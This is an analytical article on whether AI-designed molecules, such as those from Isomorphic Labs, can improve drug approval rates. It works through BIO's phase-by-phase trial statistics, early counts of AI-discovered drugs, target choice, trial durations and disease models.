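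Shaywitz argues more broadly that genomics, high-throughput testing and other real advances did not clearly make drug research more productive. Jack Scannell, a drug-industry analyst, found that the cost of developing a new drug had doubled about every nine years since 1950, and in 2012 he named the trend Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). This history is a good reason for caution, but it is weak evidence about what any particular new tool can do. Kazimi, who runs Nimbus, which found zasocitinib, warns in *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026) that expertise tempts people to apply old assumptions to new ideas.

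The failure statistics also leave out targets for which chemists couldn't make a molecule at all, because they cover only drugs that reached trials. KRAS would have been missing from Hwang's study for this reason, although the whole problem with KRAS was making a molecule. So the sceptics can be right about why drugs fail in trials while Isomorphic is right that better design would open up valuable targets.

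Companies seem reluctant to try new targets. About a quarter of the drug projects under way in 2024 were aimed at just 37 targets, according to an analysis by L.E.K. Consulting that Deep Phenotype cites. The number of new targets entering the pipeline fell from around 100 a year before the pandemic to 30 in 2024. Isomorphic has chosen a good area to work on if some of the neglected targets have strong evidence behind them and were passed over only because chemists found it too hard to design molecules for them.

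### The odds, phase by phase

The 10% that Murdoch hoped to improve on is rounded. A 2021 report by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), an American trade group, and two partners covered more than 9,000 drug programmes from 2011 to 2020.

| Step | All drugs | Cancer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 to Phase 2 | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| Phase 2 to Phase 3 | 28.9% | 24.6% |
| Phase 3 to application for approval | 57.8% | 47.7% |
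| Application to approval | 90.6% | 92.0% |
| All four steps | 7.9% | 5.3% |

Wong, Siah and Lo got a different overall rate, 13.8%, for an earlier period, partly because they inferred the results of trials missing from their records. Their rate for cancer was only 3.4%. By either estimate, Isomorphic has chosen to start in one of the hardest fields. But a drug for patients with a particular mutation has better odds than most. BIO found that programmes that used a biological marker to select patients reached approval 16% of the time, compared with 8% for the rest.

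Jayatunga and colleagues published the first systematic count of AI-discovered drugs in 2024. They reported success rates of 80% to 90% in Phase 1, where 21 of 24 drugs succeeded, and about 40% in Phase 2, where 4 of 10 did. With so few drugs, the true rate could be from 68% to 97% in Phase 1 and from 12% to 74% in Phase 2.

The AI drugs' Phase 1 success rate looks clearly better than BIO's 52%, but the comparison is unfair because BIO counts a drug as a failure if its maker runs out of money after a successful Phase 1 trial. The AI drugs' rate counts how many trials went well, so it will look better than BIO's. Their lead over the FDA's general figure of 70% is much less certain. If their true rate were 70%, 24 drugs would still do this well about one time in 25.

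The mix of drugs also raises the success rate. Jayatunga's team included old compounds for which AI had found a new use, and a compound that people have already taken safely is likely to pass a safety trial. The team also counted only drugs that had finished a phase by the end of 2023, and drugs aimed at well-known targets may have finished sooner. AI-designed molecules may well be safer than average, but the count can't show how much of the difference comes from design.

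In Phase 2, AI-discovered drugs may do no better than ordinary ones. Ten ordinary drugs, each with BIO's 29% chance, would produce four or more successes about a third of the time. *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds*, a blog post about IsoDDE, concludes that AI has learned to predict whether patients will tolerate a molecule but not yet whether it will work. That may be true, but ten drugs are too few to show it. Jayanth, in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, is more hopeful that AI will improve Phase 2 and 3 results as companies use it to choose targets. His article is on the website of BCG, a consultancy that advises drug companies.

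Adding two later results, rentosertib's success and REC-994's failure, barely changes the Phase 2 success rate, which becomes 5 out of 12, or 42%. A proper update would include every drug that has finished Phase 2 since 2023, and might give a quite different rate.

### What the arithmetic allows

Suppose, generously, that Jayatunga's rates hold for every future AI-designed drug, and that the later steps stay as BIO found them.

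| Assumption | Approved, all drugs | Approved, cancer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| BIO's rates | 7.9% | 5.3% |
| Phase 1 rises to 85% | 12.9% | 9.2% |
| Phase 2 rises to 40% | 10.9% | 8.6% |
| Both rise | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| No drug ever fails Phase 1 | 15.1% | 10.8% |

More than doubling the success rate would be worth many billions of dollars to the industry, but more than four in five drugs would still fail. Even if every drug were safe enough to pass Phase 1, about 85% would fail later.

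The second row is also optimistic, because it uses today's Phase 2 success rate for the extra drugs that get through Phase 1, and those drugs might do worse. If a safer molecule with a badly chosen target passes Phase 1, it will probably fail in Phase 2, after the company has spent far more on it.

Raising the success rate by one percentage point increases approvals more in Phase 2 than in Phase 1. The overall chance of success is the product of the rates at four steps, so the same gain matters more at a step with a lower starting rate. Going from 29% to 30% in Phase 2 raises the number of approvals by about 3.5%, whereas going from 52% to 53% in Phase 1 raises it by 1.9%. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), by Shaywitz, Andreas Bender, Scannell and others, reports a similar result from a fuller model. It compares equal improvements in speed, cost and success across the whole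 process, and finds that success around Phase 2 matters most. Yet much AI work goes into finding molecules that bind, where data are plentiful. Public databases already list more than a million active ligands, while only a few thousand drugs are on the market.

### How much depends on the target

A drug needs both a suitable target and a molecule that works on it. If drugs aimed at the wrong target never win approval, the success rate can't exceed the share of drugs with the right target, however good the molecules are. Suppose 15% of the drugs entering trials have the right target. The 8% that win approval are then already about half of the drugs that could succeed, and perfect molecules would at most about double the success rate. If 60% have the right target, most of today's failures come from molecules, trials or money, and better design could raise the success rate much further.

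Nobody knows the true share, and much of the disagreement between Isomorphic and its critics is about how large it is. The efficacy figures suggest it's fairly low. Murdoch's near certainty would be justified only if the share were close to 100%. Isomorphic could reach that only by choosing targets much better than anyone does now or by working solely on targets that other drugs have already proved.

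AstraZeneca is the best example of a company improving its odds. From 2005 to 2010, only 4% of its drug candidates got from nomination through Phase 3. It then began to demand better evidence that the target mattered, that enough of the drug would reach it, and that the trial had the right patients. From 2012 to 2016, the rate was 19%. AstraZeneca says its remaining failures came mainly from wrong ideas about the disease. Isomorphic could fairly argue that better molecules probably contributed to the gain, since getting enough drug to the target is partly a design problem. But AstraZeneca made these changes at the same time, so we can't tell from the figures how much better molecules helped.

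Genetics is one of the few ways to tell in advance that a target is good. If people born with a less active version of a gene rarely get a disease, a drug that blocks the gene's protein may protect others. In 2024 Minikel and colleagues found that drugs with genetic support of this general kind were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials as drugs without it. When the support came from genes that cause rare inherited diseases, they were 3.7 times as likely to succeed.

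If one drug in ten has genetic support and the overall success rate is 7.9%, then unsupported drugs succeed 6.8% of the time and supported ones 17.7%. The 17.7% is almost exactly the result of improving both Phase 1 and Phase 2 in the table above. Picking targets with genetic support could help about as much as the improvement that Jayatunga's figures imply, and a company can both pick such targets and design better molecules. More than 80% of the supported drugs would still fail, and the comparison is rough because genetically supported targets may also be better studied in other ways.

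Cancer researchers look mostly for mutations in the tumour itself. The imaginary pill targets a mutated enzyme, so it does well by this standard. If Isomorphic's first drug has a similar target, its odds of success are probably better than 5%, though mostly because of the target.

### Faster design and slow trials

Fiona Marshall of Novartis thinks that AI could eventually take five years off the discovery stage, according to Lichtenberg, but that companies can't use it to skip human safety trials. (Five years is all of Hassabis's average discovery time, so she presumably counts from an earlier point.)

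Deep Phenotype estimates how much AI could shorten the rest, from choosing a candidate to launching the drug.

| Part of the process | Months now | Months AI might save |
|---|---|---|
| Preclinical work | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Setting up and running trials | 26 | 10 to 16 |
| Treating and following patients | 54 | 0 |
| Regulator's final review | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 108 | 12 to 19 |

Under Deep Phenotype's assumptions, AI would save 11% to 17% of the nine years. The assumption that it would save no time in regulatory review may be too pessimistic, since the FDA already reviews some drugs faster than others. But half of the nine years is spent treating patients and waiting for the results.

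Hassabis's five years of discovery bring the total to 14 years. Cutting discovery to six months would reduce that to nine and a half, and the savings in the table would reduce it further, to about eight. Patients would benefit from getting a successful drug about six years sooner, even if the success rate never changed.

A better molecule can also shorten a trial by reducing the number of patients it needs, which the table leaves out. That number falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients to show that it works. Hospitals can recruit 100 people much faster than 400. But each patient still has to take the drug for long enough to show a benefit, which may be two months for a shrinking tumour and years for a slow brain disease.

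Hassabis described a two-step plan on the podcast 20VC, according to Hvylya's *Hassabis outlines a two-step strategy for AI to transform drug discovery*. Isomorphic would first complete its design engine, which he expected to take five to ten years, and would then try to persuade regulators to shorten trials. To persuade them, it would need a long record of AI predictions that matched what happened in patients, which it can't start building until it has drugs in trials.

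### Would cleaner tests of a target help?

Isomorphic's supporters can argue that a more selective molecule is valuable even when it fails. If the imaginary pill blocks 95% of the mutated enzyme at a tolerable dose and patients' tumours keep growing, the team can be fairly sure that the target was wrong and drop it. If side effects had limited the dose so that the pill blocked only half of the enzyme, the team wouldn't know whether to drop the target or look for a better molecule. Exscientia had roughly this problem with EXS-21546.

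This is a good argument, and it is strongest when the target is right, because a cleaner molecule may then make an excellent drug instead of a mediocre one, as seems to have happened with zasocitinib. If the target is wrong, the drug still fails, and what the company learns can help only later projects. To learn from the failure, the company must have measured how much of the target the drug blocked, which in cancer often means taking a tumour sample.

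A selective drug isn't always best for patients. Scannell told the Timmerman Report that some of the best drugs may be "magic shotguns" that hit several targets at once, and gave the example of clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that acts on many receptors. Software could design a molecule to hit five receptors if researchers knew which five to target, but nobody had worked out the right combination for clozapine before doctors saw its effects. This objection matters more in psychiatry than in cancers driven by one mutation, so it applies less to Isomorphic's first drugs.

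### Would more attempts help?

If design becomes cheap, a company can test more drugs. If 20 of Isomorphic's programmes each put a cancer drug into trials, and each drug had a 5.3% chance of approval, the company would expect about one approval and have a 66% chance of at least one. If each drug's chance were 14.9%, it would expect about three.

So more attempts should produce more drugs, though each trial remains as likely to fail as before. But to get 24 approved cancer drugs a year, the low end of "dozens", a company would have to start trials of about 450 drugs a year at today's success rate, or about 160 at the improved one. Even $5 billion wouldn't pay for that many trials, and each failed trial takes up the time of patients who could have joined another.

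More candidates help more if researchers can pick the best ones before the trial. They do this with disease models, such as tumour cells in a dish or mice with a human tumour. Scannell argues in Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell* that giving AI data from poor disease models only produces wrong answers faster, and that a slightly better disease model helps a surprising amount.

A numerical example illustrates his point. Suppose that candidates' results in a disease model and their effectiveness in patients both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.4 between them. If a company picks the top scorer from 1,000 candidates, its pick will on average be 1.30 standard deviations more effective than a typical candidate. Testing 10,000 candidates raises that to 1.54. But keeping the original 1,000 and using a disease model with a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 1.62, so a modest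 improvement in the model helps more than a tenfold increase in the number of candidates. Isomorphic's software greatly increases the number of molecules a team can consider. It raises the correlation mainly for properties it predicts well, such as binding, and much less for whether blocking the target will help a patient.

### Isomorphic's investment in biology

In its November 2026 funding release, Isomorphic Labs said it would go "deeper into new biology" and work with partners on "mechanistic disease biology". A month earlier, Isomorphic, Google DeepMind and Meta had together put $300 million into the Virtual Biology Initiative, a $1.8 billion effort to produce open data on how cells respond to changes (Biohub, *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data*, 2026). Hassabis hopes to build a "virtual cell", a program that would predict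 an intervention's effects before anyone tries it on a patient.

This is the most direct answer to the critics, because it addresses the problem they describe. It also suggests that Isomorphic largely agrees with them about what better molecules can do alone. Paying for open data makes sense here because no single company has much reason to pay for a better disease model. Shaywitz, citing Scannell, points out that a company can patent a molecule but struggles to profit from a better disease model, since rivals can use it too.

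Cell biology will be harder for AI to learn than protein structure. AlphaFold could learn from proteins in every kind of organism because they all fold by the same physics, but human diseases vary far more. Deep Phenotype calculates that switching off each human gene in each of a few hundred cell types would take around 10 million experiments, about a thousand times as many as laboratories have done. Those experiments still wouldn't cover combinations of genes, the effects of time and dose, or interactions between cells in a living body. For reasons like these, Dogum doubts in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* that AI will cure most diseases within ten years.

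Isomorphic may not need anything so complete. Koller thinks models of particular diseases could be enough to make medicines. Isomorphic works mainly on cancer and immune disease, so it could start with the cell types involved in those diseases. Given how fast AI is improving, useful results might come within a few years, but that will be too late to guide the choice of target for the drugs Isomorphic is now preparing for its first trials.
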